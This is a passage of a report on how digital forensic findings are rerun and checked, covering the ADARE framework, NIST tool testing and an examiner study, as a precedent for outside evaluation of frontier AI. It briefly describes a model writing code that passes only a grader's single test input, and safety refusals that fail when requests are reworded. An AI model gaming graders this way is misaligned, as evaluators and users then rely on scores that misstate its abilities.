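# Rerunning the Experiment: Forensic Reproducibility as a Precedent for Outside Evaluation of Frontier AI

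## What it means to reproduce a finding

Digital forensics is the examination of computers, phones and other devices to establish what happened on them, usually for a court, an employer or the police. AI evaluation is the testing of AI models to establish what they can do and how safely they behave. Both produce findings, which are claims drawn from an examination or a test. Judges, regulators or customers who had no part in the work must then decide whether to rely on those findings. One way to settle a doubt is to repeat the work and see whether the result is the same. Some forensic researchers now publish whole experiments so that outsiders can do this. It is less clear whether outsiders could check frontier AI models (the most capable of their day) in the same way, because most never leave their developers' servers.

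A forensic examiner might claim that someone deleted a file at 14:02. When a Windows user moves a file to the Recycle Bin, the operating system writes a small companion file that holds the original location, the size and the time of deletion. Examiners call such a trace an artifact. The examiner copies the disk and opens the copy in a forensic tool, which finds the artifact and turns the stored number into a readable time. To check the claim, a defence expert needs an identical copy of the disk, the name and version of the tool, and its settings, especially the time zone. The expert also needs evidence from outside the disk that this version of Windows writes that time at the moment of deletion and at no other. To get that evidence, someone has to delete a file on a test machine at a known time and check what Windows records. Külper, Lambertz and Rybalka (2026) automated this kind of check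 in a framework called ADARE, because updates to operating systems and tools can change the traces without anyone noticing.

Suppose the claim is that an AI model solves 77% of the tasks it was given, for example by repairing 385 of 500 faults in real computer programs. Several separate things went into that number, and what a doubter needs to check it depends on what they were.

### The parts of an AI evaluation

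An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the very large set of numbers learned in training. Whoever has the weights can run the model. Some developers let anyone download them, and these models are called open-weight. Others keep the weights private and let outsiders use the model only through an API, an interface that accepts a request and returns the model's output.

The tasks are the questions or jobs that the tester sets. The scaffold is the software around the model that writes the prompts, gives the model tools such as a command line, returns the result of each command to it and determines when to stop. A grader then scores the model's work. For program repairs, the grader is usually a set of automatic tests; for other tasks, it may be an answer key, a human marker or a second AI model. The transcript is the full record of what the model received and produced.

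The 77% score depends on the model, the 500 tasks, the scaffold with its settings, and the grader. If the tester halves the number of turns the scaffold allows, the score may fall even though the model's weights are the same. Someone who doubts the score therefore needs access to all four, and would also benefit from asking for the transcripts.

The doubters with the means to use all this are mostly organisations. Governments have set up testing institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce. Nonprofits such as METR, a research group in California, test how well models carry out long tasks on their own. University researchers write many of the public task sets and run models on them. Some testers are commercial. Artificial Analysis compares new models on a common set of tests, and developers pay security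 firms to try to break their models' safeguards. Strictly, an outside party is a person or body that did not produce the result and is not controlled by whoever did. How well a tester working under a developer's contract fits that definition depends on the contract.

### Three words and their rival meanings

Repeatability means that the same team gets consistent results at different times with the same setup. Reproducibility means that an independent party gets consistent results using the same materials and procedure. Replicability means that an independent party reaches the same conclusion using new data or its own implementation. A rerun repeats a published experiment with the same materials and steps, so it tests repeatability when the original team does it and reproducibility when an outsider does.

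These definitions stay close to those in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report requested by the US Congress. Its committee defined reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same input data, computational steps, methods and code, under the same conditions of analysis. It used replicability for separate studies that address the same question, each with its own data. To make results reproducible, the National Academies recommended that researchers supply the data, a description of the method that a computer can execute if possible, and details of the computing environment, including the operating system, hardware and software libraries. The committee would count a new study by the original investigators in their own laboratory as a replication. This report uses the term more narrowly, because a doubter wants somebody else to have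 done the study.

The committee also noted that "reproducible" can describe work that others *could* check, because the materials are available, or work that others *have* checked. Work of the first kind can still fail when someone checks it. The National Academies described a political science journal that had a university recompute the results of every article before publication; of the first 116 articles, 8 came out right on the first attempt. Often the difficulty is getting someone else's code to run at all. In *A Framework for Supporting the Reproducibility of Computational Experiments*, Costa, Barbosa and Cunha (2025) tried their own packaging tool on 18 published experiments. Sixteen ran, and all sixteen gave the published results.

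Other writers use the same words the other way round. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, traced the confusion through several decades of papers. By 2006 a convention existed in which a second researcher "reproduces" a result with the original data and code and "replicates" it with new data. In 2009 Chris Drummond swapped the terms in a workshop paper on machine learning, offering little more defence than "I think it reasonable", and others followed. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, instead took the swapped sense from a vocabulary for physical measurement, and in 2016 adopted it for the badges it attaches to papers. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) reversed the two words but did not change the old badges, so a paper with a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 has passed the same check as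 one with a "Results Reproduced" badge from 2021.

The meaning of repeatability has been less disputed, although *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), a survey centred on high-performance computing, notes that computer scientists sometimes confuse it with reproducibility. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, proposed five terms for AI research: repeatability, "dependent" and "independent" reproducibility, and "direct" and "conceptual" replicability.

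Forensic definitions of reproducibility differ in what may change between tests. The international standard on collecting and preserving digital evidence (ISO/IEC, 2012) defines it as getting the same test results in a different testing environment, such as with a different computer, hard drive or operator. Brunty (2021), a forensic practitioner, attributes much the same definition to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which the method stays the same but the phone or drive differs. PCAST, the US president's council of scientific advisers, reviewed forensic methods such as fingerprint comparison in 2016. It calls a method reproducible when there is a known probability that different examiners will get the same result from the same samples. OSDFIR's *"Forensics tools" where are your tests?*, a post on a digital forensics blog, uses the term more loosely to mean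 consistent results from different examiners, who may also use different tools or methods.

| Usage | Same team, same setup | Different team, original materials | Different team, new data or own tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | no term of their own | reproducibility | replicability |
| ACM, 2016 to May 2020 | repeatability | replicability | reproducibility |
| ACM, since May 2020 | repeatability | reproducibility | replicability |
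| ISO/IEC | repeatability | reproducibility | no separate term |
| PCAST | repeatability | reproducibility | no separate term |
| OSDFIR | repeatability | reproducibility | reproducibility |
| From here on | repeatability | reproducibility | replicability |

A practical reason not to extend "reproducibility" to different tools is that when two examiners use different tools and disagree, nobody can tell at once why, even though agreement between them would be stronger evidence than a match between two runs of one tool. They may have looked in different places, since two examiners can find different subsets of the relevant information simply because there are several ways to search for it, according to NIST's *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022). The statistician David Donoho and colleagues, whom Barba quotes, made the general point in 2009 that if a second team rebuilds the software from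 scratch and gets a different answer, the two teams can explain the gap only if both worked reproducibly and can compare code and data in detail.

### Some hard cases

Suppose the forensic tool wrongly adds the summer-time hour to dates in winter, so a deletion at 13:02 appears as 14:02. A second examiner at another laboratory, using the same disk copy and the same version of the tool, also gets 14:02 and so reproduces a false finding. A third examiner reads the stored number with a different program and gets 13:02. This is a failed replication, but it is much more useful because it reveals the fault. Under the blog's definition, both checks test reproducibility, even though only the third examiner's could catch the fault. Serious faults seem to be rare in widely used tools. NIST (2022) reported that most of the more than 250 tools it had tested did their job with only minor anomalies, but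 acknowledged that nobody can test every combination of tool and evidence source.

If the original team reruns its own experiment on another computer and gets the same result, that does not count towards reproducibility here, because no independent party took part. It would count for ISO/IEC, which list a different computer among the things that make a testing environment different. If the team moved the whole software setup across, for instance in a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one), it has shown repeatability and also that the physical machine made no difference. If it changed the version of Windows as well, it has learned something about how widely the finding holds, but the same people, with the same blind spots, ran both tests. *Towards a conceptual model for promoting digital forensics experiments* (OliveiraJr, Zorzo and Neu, 2020) calls a repeat by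 the original research group "internal" and one by another group "external". An AI developer's repeat of its own test in a second data centre is therefore internal.

A new test of the same ability checks whether a finding can be replicated. Suppose an outside group writes 500 new repair tasks, gives them to the same model and gets 71%. This supports the broader conclusion that the model can repair most faults of this sort, but it neither confirms nor refutes the original figure of 77%, which was measured on other tasks. The National Academies allow for this kind of answer when they say that replication may be a matter of degree. If the new score were 40%, the group would not know why. Its tasks might be harder, its scaffold might be worse, or the model might have seen the original tasks in training. Running the original 500 tasks with the original scaffold would at least narrow down the explanations,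 so a group that wants to replicate a result has good reason to reproduce it first.

AI testers often do something in between, running the published tasks with their own scaffold. By the definitions above, this is an attempt at replication because the implementation is new, and a lower score does not show that the developer's number was wrong. Even in a plain rerun, a model may answer the same question differently, and a strict reader might call its output new data. It makes more sense to treat the model, tasks, scaffold and grader as the materials and the output as the result, with some allowance for chance.

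### What a matching result leaves open

The main limit, as the National Academies point out, is that if the source code contains a mistake, a second researcher who runs the same code will get consistent but incorrect results. Their report also describes an archery target with three arrows packed tightly together in the outer ring. Someone who could not see the bull's eye might take the tight grouping for good shooting. The forensic researcher Eoghan Casey, in work that OliveiraJr and colleagues summarise, likewise warned that a systematic error can be hard to detect even over many runs of one experiment.

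People can also agree on a wrong answer. PCAST recount the case of Stephan Cowans, who was convicted of shooting a Boston police officer after two fingerprint experts both testified that the attacker's thumbprint was his. He spent more than five years in prison before DNA tests on several items ruled him out. For this reason PCAST require a valid method to be accurate as well as repeatable and reproducible. Measuring accuracy takes a different kind of study, in which the researchers already know the right answers. In the FBI's study of fingerprint comparison, which PCAST cited as a model, 169 examiners compared prints from a pool of 744 pairs.

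An AI evaluation can go wrong in the same way through its grader. Suppose the automatic tests for one code repair try only a single input, and the model writes code that handles only that input. The grader marks the task as solved, and will do so for everyone who reruns the evaluation.

Drummond called an exact rerun impoverished compared with a fresh experiment under varied conditions. Gent (2013), in *The Recomputation Manifesto*, answered with the example of cold fusion, the 1989 claim of nuclear fusion at room temperature. If anyone could rerun those original experiments exactly, they could find the flaw or, if they found none, investigate whatever had produced the effect. The National Academies describe a case in which an economist trying to reproduce earlier results uncovered errors in a statistics program that many colleagues relied on. Gent has the stronger argument, with one qualification: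 the economist found the errors by examining the materials as well as comparing final numbers. Gent himself points out that a sealed virtual machine with no source code is enough for an exact rerun, but someone who has only that can confirm a number without being able to see where it came from. Someone who can reach a model only through an API is in much the same position with respect to the model, though they may still be able to inspect the tasks, the grader and the transcripts.

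A score can also be correct and reproducible but measure the wrong thing. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what people take it to represent. OliveiraJr and colleagues give an example from forensics, an experiment that judged the quality of an examination by the number of items of evidence recovered, counting every item equally. An examiner who found forty trivial files and missed the one that mattered would score well. The 77% has the same problem if a buyer reads it as the share of a programmer's work that the model can take over, since a programmer also has to find out what the customer wants. Safety results are even more vulnerable to this problem. A model may refuse 99% of a fixed list of dangerous requests every time anyone reruns the test, yet comply when a user rewords a request or makes it in another language.

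## How a shared forensic experiment works

Three researchers at Fraunhofer FKIE, a research institute in Bonn, wrote ADARE, the open-source framework for automating forensic checks. Külper and colleagues describe it in *Do you dare to try Test-Driven Forensics?*, a paper on the programme of the 2026 US meeting of DFRWS, a digital forensics conference. They point out that much of what examiners know about artifacts comes from manual experiments written up in informal places such as blog posts, which are unsuitable for use in court.

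The proposed remedy borrows automated testing from software engineering. A researcher writes down in advance what a user's action should leave on the disk, or what a forensic tool should report about it, in a form that a computer can check. When a new version of Windows or of the tool comes out, anyone can rerun the check. Software engineers call this regression testing, which means checking that something still works after a change.

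### From a clean machine to a shared result

An ADARE experiment consists of simulated user actions and tests of their effects. The researcher lists both in a playbook, a text file that people and programs can read. The experiment's environment is always a virtual machine. Each run starts from a snapshot, a saved state of that machine, so files left over from one run cannot affect the next.

A small helper program, the agent, runs inside the virtual machine, while ADARE runs on the host computer. ADARE sends the agent one command from the playbook, waits for it to finish, processes the result and sends the next.

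For a mouse click, ADARE takes a screenshot, searches it for the right icon or word, and clicks the match. The playbook can name a menu entry such as "Move to Trash" instead of a pixel position, so it still works at a different screen resolution. A script could delete the file much more easily, but earlier research that Külper and colleagues cite found that the kind of automation affects the traces, and that low-level scripts often leave different metadata from a person using the mouse.

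Commands in the playbook can also be tests, and Külper and colleagues call running one after every action state transition testing. These tests can detect a temporary file that the system deletes before the experiment ends, which examining only the final disk would miss. They also help establish causes. If a log entry is absent before a click and present after it, the click is the likely cause, although a background process could have written the entry in the same few seconds.

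A test can cover anything from a single value in a database to all the traces of a long series of actions. A playbook can also save a value during the run and use it later, for example by recording the time immediately after deleting a file and comparing it with the time in the Recycle Bin artifact. A defence expert needs this evidence to judge a claim that someone deleted a file at 14:02. The developers have published a demonstration experiment on the Windows 11 Recycle Bin.

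ADARE stores the results and logs in a database. The researcher can then upload the playbook, a specification of the environment and any new test functions to ADARE's web platform. Moderators review each submission for scientific soundness, duplication and legal problems before it joins the public collection. Others can download the experiment, run it on their own machines and upload their results. The platform awards badges to active contributors.

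Külper and colleagues call this arrangement hybrid governance. A single body running every validation could keep standards high but would fall behind software updates, while letting anyone publish anything would be faster but make quality uneven. ADARE therefore centralises the review of experiments and leaves the reruns to the community. Moderators can reject an experiment, but its author could still publish the playbook elsewhere because the software that runs it is open source.

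### Moving a file to the trash

The paper includes a minimal playbook that moves a file to the trash on a Linux desktop. It has five actions and two tests:

1. Create a file called secret.txt in the user's Documents folder.
2. Click the file manager's icon in the taskbar.
3. Click the word "Documents".
4. Right-click the name "secret.txt".
5. Click "Move to Trash".
6. Test whether the trash's "files" folder contains a file called secret.txt.
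7. Test whether the trash's "info" folder contains a file called secret.txt.trashinfo.

The two folders come from a common standard for Linux desktops by Ramendik, Faure and colleagues (2014). When a user trashes a file, the desktop must move it into "files" and write a matching record into "info". The record holds the file's original location and the date and time of deletion.

The test of the "files" folder checks only that it contains something called secret.txt. It would pass if the file's contents had changed, or if the desktop had made a copy and left the original in Documents. It could also fail on a desktop that follows the standard, because Ramendik and colleagues let each desktop choose the names in "files" as long as each is unique. If the trash already held a secret.txt from an earlier run, the new file would need another name, and the test would find the old file and pass even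 if the new deletion had failed. Starting from a clean snapshot prevents this.

The test of the "info" folder checks that a record exists but not what it contains, so a record with the wrong deletion time would pass. An examiner would care about that time more than anything else in the trash. The standard also specifies local time, in a format that has no field for a time zone, so an examiner who reads 14:02 in the record still has to find out which zone the computer was set to.

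For their first case study, Külper and colleagues wrote stricter tests to find out whether the way a user deletes a file affects the trash. Their playbooks deleted files through two graphical file managers, Nautilus and Dolphin, and through three command-line tools. They used four versions of Ubuntu, from 18.04 to 24.04, and two of Fedora KDE, another Linux system. After each deletion, ADARE checked that the original file was gone, that a file of the same name was in "files", that the record existed, and that the record held the right path and a time matching the deletion. Every test passed, and they all passed again for files in three different folders.

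The hypothesis was that all these methods produce identical traces, but four tests cannot show this. They would miss an extra line in the record, for instance. The result is also unsurprising, since the standard was designed to let different desktops share one trash. It is most useful as a baseline, because the same playbooks will fail if a later release departs from the standard in any of the four respects. An examiner should not extend the finding to a USB stick, however, because the case study covered only the user's home folder and the standard lets desktops treat other drives differently. Some create a trash folder on the drive itself, while others move the file to the user's main trash or refuse to trash it.

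### A document last visited in 1969

The second case study did find differences between systems. Many Linux desktops keep a list of recently used documents in a file called recently-used.xbel. ADARE created a document and opened it once on versions 20.04, 22.04 and 24.04 of both Ubuntu and Kubuntu, a variant of Ubuntu with a different desktop. It then checked whether the list existed and whether its counts and times were right.

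On Kubuntu, the list was missing in 20.04 and 22.04 but present in 24.04, so an examiner who found no list on an older Kubuntu machine could not conclude that the user had opened nothing. Ubuntu created the list in all three versions, but 20.04 always gave the time of the last visit as 23:59:59 on 31 December 1969. These systems count time in seconds from the start of 1970, so the stored number was −1. Later versions gave a time that matched the opening of the document and included fractions of a second.

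Külper and colleagues do not explain the −1, but a likely cause is in the source code of GLib, a software library that the Ubuntu desktop uses. According to Launchpad's *glib2.0 source package in Focal*, Ubuntu 20.04 came with GLib 2.64. For version 2.66, Withnall (2020), in *gbookmarkfile*, replaced code that used −1 to mean "not set" and then converted it to a date like any other number. The new code used a date type that can be empty. Two days later, Bassi (2020), in *Initialize the visited time of a new GBookmarkFile*, made GLib fill an empty "visited" time with the current time when a document is added to the list.

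If later Ubuntu versions do that, the matching time is weaker evidence than it appears. The experiment opened a new document only once, so the document probably joined the list at that moment. A desktop that recorded when documents joined the list, but not when anyone visited them, would pass the same test. *Visited and modified times for GtkRecentInfo are inaccurate* (Zhurakhinskaya, 2009) gives reason to suspect this behavior. It complained that the "visited" time always seemed to equal the time of adding. A developer replied that the desktop's toolkit never set the "visited" time, and the project closed the report in 2016 without a fix. Someone could settle the matter by adding a few lines to the playbook that reopen the document an hour later and check whether the time changes.

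### Checking the tools

The other three case studies tested forensic tools. One of these tools was PECmd, a command-line program that reads Windows Prefetch files. Windows keeps these files to help programs start faster, and examiners use them to find out how often a program ran and when it last ran. ADARE started the Windows registry editor ten times on Windows 11 and ran PECmd after each start. To pass, PECmd had to report a run count that rose by one each time and a last-run time that matched the recorded start within a small tolerance. It passed at all ten steps.

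This test is a good demonstration of checking after every action, because a single check at the end could have confirmed the total of ten but not the nine counts before it. It is a narrow validation of PECmd, since it covers only one program on one version of Windows. It also tests Windows and PECmd together, so if it had failed, someone would still have had to find out whether Windows wrote the wrong number or PECmd misread the right one.

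Another case study compared three programs that read LNK files, the Windows shortcuts to files and programs, which criminals sometimes use to deliver malware. Külper and colleagues took three malicious LNK files from VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. One had a valid structure, and the other two had extra data at the end. LECmd, running on Windows 11, and ExifTool, running on Ubuntu, read all three. The third program, lnkinfo, also on Ubuntu, read the valid file but failed on the other two because it enforces strict size limits. LECmd reported the most detail and ExifTool the least.

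The programs write their output in different formats, so the researchers had to line up the fields by hand before comparing them. The results table records whether each program could read each file, which is a weaker standard than whether it read the file correctly. The lnkinfo result applies to release 20181227, and a newer release may behave differently, which is a reason to publish the version with the finding, as the paper does.

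### Twenty-five versions of Autopsy

The largest case study concerned Autopsy, a widely used forensic program with a graphical interface. Its Recent Activity module collects traces of user activity, such as web history, recently opened documents, USB devices and deleted files. Autopsy can export these as an Excel workbook with a sheet for each kind of trace. Külper and colleagues asked whether every version of Autopsy produces the same workbook from the same disk.

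The experiment used a single Windows disk image, a complete copy of a disk, from a collection that NIST maintains for testing tools and training examiners. Each of 25 versions of Autopsy, from 4.4.0 to 4.22.1, processed this image. ADARE clicked through the same steps in every version, as an examiner would, with small adaptations where the interface had changed. The workbook from 4.4.0, the oldest version, served as the expected result, and the same procedure compared each of the other 24 workbooks with it.

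| Difference from the 4.4.0 workbook | Number found |
|---|---|
| No Excel report at all | 1 version |
| Structural change, such as a new or missing sheet or column | 4 |
| Added row | 6 |
| Removed row | 0 |
| Changed cell content | 16 |

Version 4.21.0 produced no report, according to the paper, and an examiner would notice that failure at once. The fault in version 4.16.0 was more dangerous because it produced a workbook without the Recycle Bin sheet. Someone who relied on the export might have concluded that the Recycle Bin held nothing of interest and missed a deletion at 14:02.

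The zero for removed rows is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because a missing sheet counts as a structural change however many rows it would have held. The distinction between added rows and changed cells also depends on a rule of thumb. The researchers treated a row as an old one with new content if at most two of its cells differed, and as a new row if more did. A stricter or looser rule would have moved some differences from one category in the table to the other.

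Külper and colleagues then checked Autopsy's official release notes for explanations of the differences. Version 4.11.0 added support for more browsers, which accounted for extra rows in the web history and web search sheets, and the notes for a later version mentioned a problem with Excel reports. They found no entry that explained the other differences, so an examiner who read the notes before upgrading would have had no warning of most of the changes.

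Some of those changes may well have been improvements. The study used the oldest version's output as the expected result, so a newer version that recovered more of the web history would count as different even though it was better. The study measures how much the output drifted but cannot show which version was right. Comparing the workbooks with a list of what is actually on the disk would show that. NIST's *Computer Forensic Reference Data Set Portal* describes the type and location of the significant artifacts for most of its images, so the comparison would be possible for many of them.

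The paper names Autopsy 4.21.0 as the version that failed to produce an Excel report, but other evidence points to 4.22.0. A copy of the release notes for the next version, 4.22.1, on SourceForge (2025) lists a fix for an error in generating Excel reports. A user on the Autopsy project's forum described that kind of failure in *Trouble with excel report on 4.22*. In the official release notes for 4.21.0, *autopsy 4.21.0*, bcarrier listed a fix for exporting to CSV (a simpler table format) but no problem with Excel. Perhaps both versions failed, or the failure occurred only on some machines, or the paper has the wrong version number. Because the playbooks are public and old versions of Autopsy remain available, anyone could settle this by running both versions on the same disk image.

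The study is also limited by its use of a single disk. Another thread on the same forum, *Missing files in Autopsy 4.21/4.22*, began when a user found that Autopsy did not show about 20,000 files on an old Mac disk. The user shared the disk image, and a second person tried it with several versions of the Sleuth Kit, the software that Autopsy uses to read disks. The files were visible in version 4.11, missing in 4.12, visible in 4.13 and missing again in 4.14. As a result, Autopsy 4.22.0 could read the disk but had trouble with Excel reports, while 4.22.1 fixed the reports but no longer showed the files. Running the tests on a Windows disk, however many times, would not have exposed this fault. The bug's return also shows why a regression test should stay in use after a bug disappears.

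### How well the runs hold up

Külper and colleagues ran every experiment at least twice from a clean snapshot. They picked one experiment at random from each case study and ran it five more times. A run counted as stable if it finished without human help or a breakdown, such as an unexpected pop-up or a word that the text recognition missed. None of the runs failed. They also moved one experiment from each case study to a second computer with a different processor. All five finished there and gave results consistent with their tests.

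These runs are evidence only of repeatability, and 25 extra runs are not many. If each run had a one-in-twenty chance of failing, all 25 would still succeed more than a quarter of the time.

The most serious obstacle the paper describes for outsiders is legal. Licences forbid the researchers to share virtual machines that contain Windows or other proprietary software, so the platform offers ready-made machines mainly for Linux. For Windows experiments, such as the one on PECmd, an outsider has to build the machine locally, using a specification, setup instructions and scripts that check the result. If the outsider's copy of Windows has a later update than the original, the experiment may differ slightly, and a mismatch could come from the update.

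A playbook can also stop working when a button in the interface moves or gets a new label. Someone then has to repair it, as the researchers had to do for some versions of Autopsy. If the repair changes the clicks, a reader has to trust that the new ones do the same job.

The agent inside the virtual machine leaves its own traces. An older framework, ForTrace++, avoids this by controlling the machine entirely from outside, but Külper and colleagues wanted to run tests between actions and decided they needed an agent inside. They accept its traces as long as these do not obscure the artifacts under study, and they ask researchers to document which traces they exclude. This is reasonable for a question about the Recycle Bin, but it would be harder to defend in a study of which programs had recently run, because the agent is one of them.

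Virtual machines are poor substitutes for some physical equipment, especially USB devices. The case studies dealt mostly with files on disk, and the researchers have yet to test computer memory or network traffic systematically. Background processes, pop-ups and remote APIs cause some variation even in a controlled run. Remote APIs can return different results from one run to the next, even from the same snapshot, because they run on outside servers.

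The last limit listed is the test oracle, the rule that defines the correct outcome. If the rule leaves something out, a real fault can pass. The minimal trash playbook would accept a wrong deletion time, and the test of recent documents would accept a "visited" time that never changes after the first visit. A reader of the playbook could spot both problems because the rule is written there in plain text.

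### The argument from precedent

The case for treating this practice as a model for AI evaluation is an argument from precedent. Outsiders can check a forensic finding by rerunning the experiment because certain conditions hold. If the same conditions hold for an evaluation of an AI model, outsiders should be able to check its result in the same way. There are six conditions, and each is a premise of the argument:

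1. Others can run the package. ADARE's playbooks, tests and environment specifications are meant to let a stranger carry out the experiment without asking its authors for help. How often strangers have done so is a separate question.

2. Agreement is well defined. Each playbook contains its own rule for passing, such as a file that must exist or a time that must match within a tolerance. Two people who run it do not have to debate whether their results are close enough.

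3. The object tested can be obtained. Anyone can download Ubuntu, Autopsy and the NIST disk image. Windows requires a licence and some work, but Microsoft sells it to the public.

4. The object stays the same. Software changes from one version to the next, which is why regression tests are useful, but a given version does not change as long as somebody keeps a copy. A researcher can install Autopsy 4.16.0 years later and look for the missing sheet.

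5. Publishing the test does not spoil it. Windows writes the same deletion record whether or not the playbook is public. A toolmaker could tune a product to a well-known disk image, but other researchers could make a new image and find out.

6. Anyone may run the test and report the result. Nobody needs the permission of Autopsy's developers to compare 25 versions and publish the faults. ADARE's moderators control what appears on their own platform, but not what people publish elsewhere.

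The argument needs all six. Without access to the model, an outsider cannot run the experiment, even with a flawless package. If the outsider can run it but is not allowed to publish, the public learns nothing from the rerun. Even with all six, a rerun shows only whether the published result can be reproduced.

The precedent supports some premises better than others. Külper and colleagues had to work to produce a package that others can run and a clear rule for when results agree, so their experience is some evidence that such work can succeed. The other premises mostly held without their effort, because ordinary software is sold to the public, comes in fixed versions and behaves the same whether or not anyone has published a test of it. Forensic researchers have therefore had less chance to learn what to do when the owner of the tested object keeps it private, changes it without notice or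 decides who may examine it.

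## How often forensic findings are rerun by others

ADARE lets outsiders rerun an experiment, but there is no known published account of anyone outside the team doing so. Külper and colleagues themselves did all the repeat runs they describe, including those on a second computer. It is too early to conclude that nobody else is interested, because the paper dates only from April 2026 and people may have uploaded results to the project's platform without writing about them. So far, the evidence that outsiders can run the package consists of its design and the team's own successful runs.

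The precedent does not depend on ADARE alone, which would be weak support. Forensic examiners have also shared test data for many years, and they sometimes examine the same evidence independently. Both practices can expose mistakes, although neither is quite the same as rerunning a published experiment.

### Test data from NIST

By 2011 NIST had been testing forensic tools for ten years. Most commercial forensic programs are closed source, so testers usually judge them by their output. As Külper and colleagues summarise the method, the tester lists the separate jobs a tool should do, such as recovering deleted files, and prepares data with known contents for each job. The tester then runs the tool and compares its output with a range of acceptable results. NIST publishes its test results and its reference disk images, most of which come with a description of their contents.

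A laboratory can use the test results to choose a tool, but it still has to confirm that the tool works on its own computers. Practitioners call this check verification, and laboratories need it for accreditation under ISO 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories. Suppose a laboratory has upgraded the program it uses to read Recycle Bin records. It can open a NIST disk image in the new version and compare the deletions the program reports with those in NIST's description. If one is missing, the laboratory finds out before it uses the new version in a real case.

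A reference image is more useful than a second opinion because two examiners with the same faulty program will agree on a wrong answer, while the image comes with a description that gives the right one. Errors in forensic tools also tend to be systematic. A tool that misreads a date once will misread it every time under the same conditions, so running it fifty times on one disk would add little. Testers learn more by varying the disks and recording which conditions cause a failure.

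NIST has passed some of the testing on to laboratories. NIST (2017) described "federated testing", a set of tests for checking copies of digital evidence, as useful to any organisation that does forensics, including law firms and companies. Researchers elsewhere also reuse NIST's data. *AutoDFBench 1.0* (2026) presents an automated benchmark for forensic tools and scripts, validated against data sets from NIST's tool-testing programme. This is good evidence that outsiders can work with shared forensic tests, although the validation checked a new benchmark, not an earlier finding.

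In its 2022 review of digital investigation techniques, NIST found that examiners often try out a proposed method, test it and circulate corrections through blogs, white papers and videos rather than through formal peer review. The exchange on the Autopsy forum about the old Mac disk was a check of this kind. Such reruns may be common, but nobody counts them, and an examiner who tries a method and gives up may never tell anyone. NIST's reviewers thought the informal process had significant benefits but was not comprehensive. They wanted every technique to undergo peer review, formal testing or an analysis of its error rate.

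In August 2026 NIST released ArtCat, a catalogue where practitioners can share what they know about artifacts, according to Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, August 12 2026* (2026). A curated catalogue should make it easier to find out how examiners interpret an artifact, but it won't show whether anyone has repeated the experiment behind an entry unless contributors record that too.

### What researchers publish

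*Digital Forensics Experimentation* (OliveiraJr, Silva and colleagues, 2022) examined 107 studies that reported digital forensics experiments and concluded that papers in the field generally lack the information someone would need to repeat the experiments. It found poor documentation of basic elements, including the hypothesis, variables, setup, data sets and statistical methods. Data sharing was also weak.

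Külper and colleagues likewise call the shortage of data sets a known problem, and cite a 2017 survey by Grajeda, Breitinger and Baggili. None of this measures how often people attempt reruns, but it suggests an upper limit on how often exact reruns can happen, since nobody can rerun an experiment exactly without knowing its original setup.

### One phone and 77 examiners

NIST has also tested the examiners themselves. For *Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners*, Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues (2022) gave volunteers the same simulated evidence from two cases. One was a possible murder, with an image of a Samsung phone, and the other was a possible theft of intellectual property, with an image of a hard drive. Each case had 24 multiple-choice questions, and participants could skip any of them. They chose their own tools and methods. The researchers called it a black-box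 study because they scored only the answers, not how participants reached them.

Seventy-seven people completed the phone test and 102 completed the hard-drive test. Nobody answered all 24 questions correctly on either test. The average was 19 correct answers for the phone and about 18.5 for the hard drive, and the lowest scores were 10 and 12. Results varied widely between questions, as these examples from the phone test show.

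| Question about the phone | Right | Wrong | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which program did the user discuss a possibly illegal deal in? | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| When did the phone record searches for a particular park? | 65 | 12 | 0 |
| When did the user last open the Tor browser? | 46 | 7 | 24 |
| How many Wi-Fi access points did the phone log? | 27 | 48 | 2 |
| Which app was connected with a deleted search term? | 19 | 40 | 18 |

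Three practitioners had rated the questions for difficulty in advance and considered the last one basic. Guttman and colleagues suggest that it was hard because an examiner had to recover the search terms, then identify the deleted one, then connect it to an app. They also note that the count in the Wi-Fi question could depend on the tool. The question included a warning to participants not to rely on the number their tools had found.

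The figures give a rough idea of how much a second examination helps. Twelve people gave the wrong time for the park searches. If another participant, picked at random, had checked one of their answers, there was a 65 in 76 chance (about 86%) that the second person had the right time. For a wrong answer to the Wi-Fi question, the chance was only 27 in 76 (about 36%). Two people with different wrong answers would at least discover that there was an error, but two who trusted the same tool might well give the same wrong answer. A second examination is therefore most dependable on questions that most examiners can already answer.

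Since the participants used their own tools, the study bears on replicability more than reproducibility. Its results also cannot be used as an error rate for real cases, and the researchers did not intend them to be. They could not verify that every participant was a practising examiner, and only 77 of the 394 people who registered for the phone test returned answers. The scenarios were harder than most casework, and an examiner would presumably spend longer on a real murder case than the two hours the researchers estimated for the test. NIST kept the answer key private, so someone with the phone image can repeat the examination but cannot check the scoring.

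In the background questions, only 25 of the 102 hard-drive participants said their laboratory was accredited, while 68 said it was not and 9 said accreditation was in progress. If that is at all typical, many examiners work without an accreditor who could ask whether they have verified their tools. NIST estimates that at least 11,000 organisations in the United States do digital forensics, far more than the 400 or so crime laboratories. It is unclear whether accreditation improves the work. Guttman and colleagues found that the usual signs of quality made no apparent difference to scores, except for completing a certification programme.

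### Eighty-four visits or one

In a 2011 Florida murder trial, two programs disagreed about the same evidence. Prosecutors accused Casey Anthony of killing her two-year-old daughter, Caylee, with chloroform and duct tape. *Casey Anthony Trial* (De Nies and Hopper, 2011), an ABC News report, says prosecutors claimed in their opening statement that Anthony had searched for chloroform 84 times. Prosecutors used the computer searches to argue that the killing was premeditated.

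John Bradley, who developed a forensic program called CacheBack, testified that someone had visited a web page about chloroform 84 times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Casey Anthony trial* (2011). The figure came from a deleted Firefox history file that examiners had recovered from the Anthony family's computer. A second program, NetAnalysis, showed only one visit.

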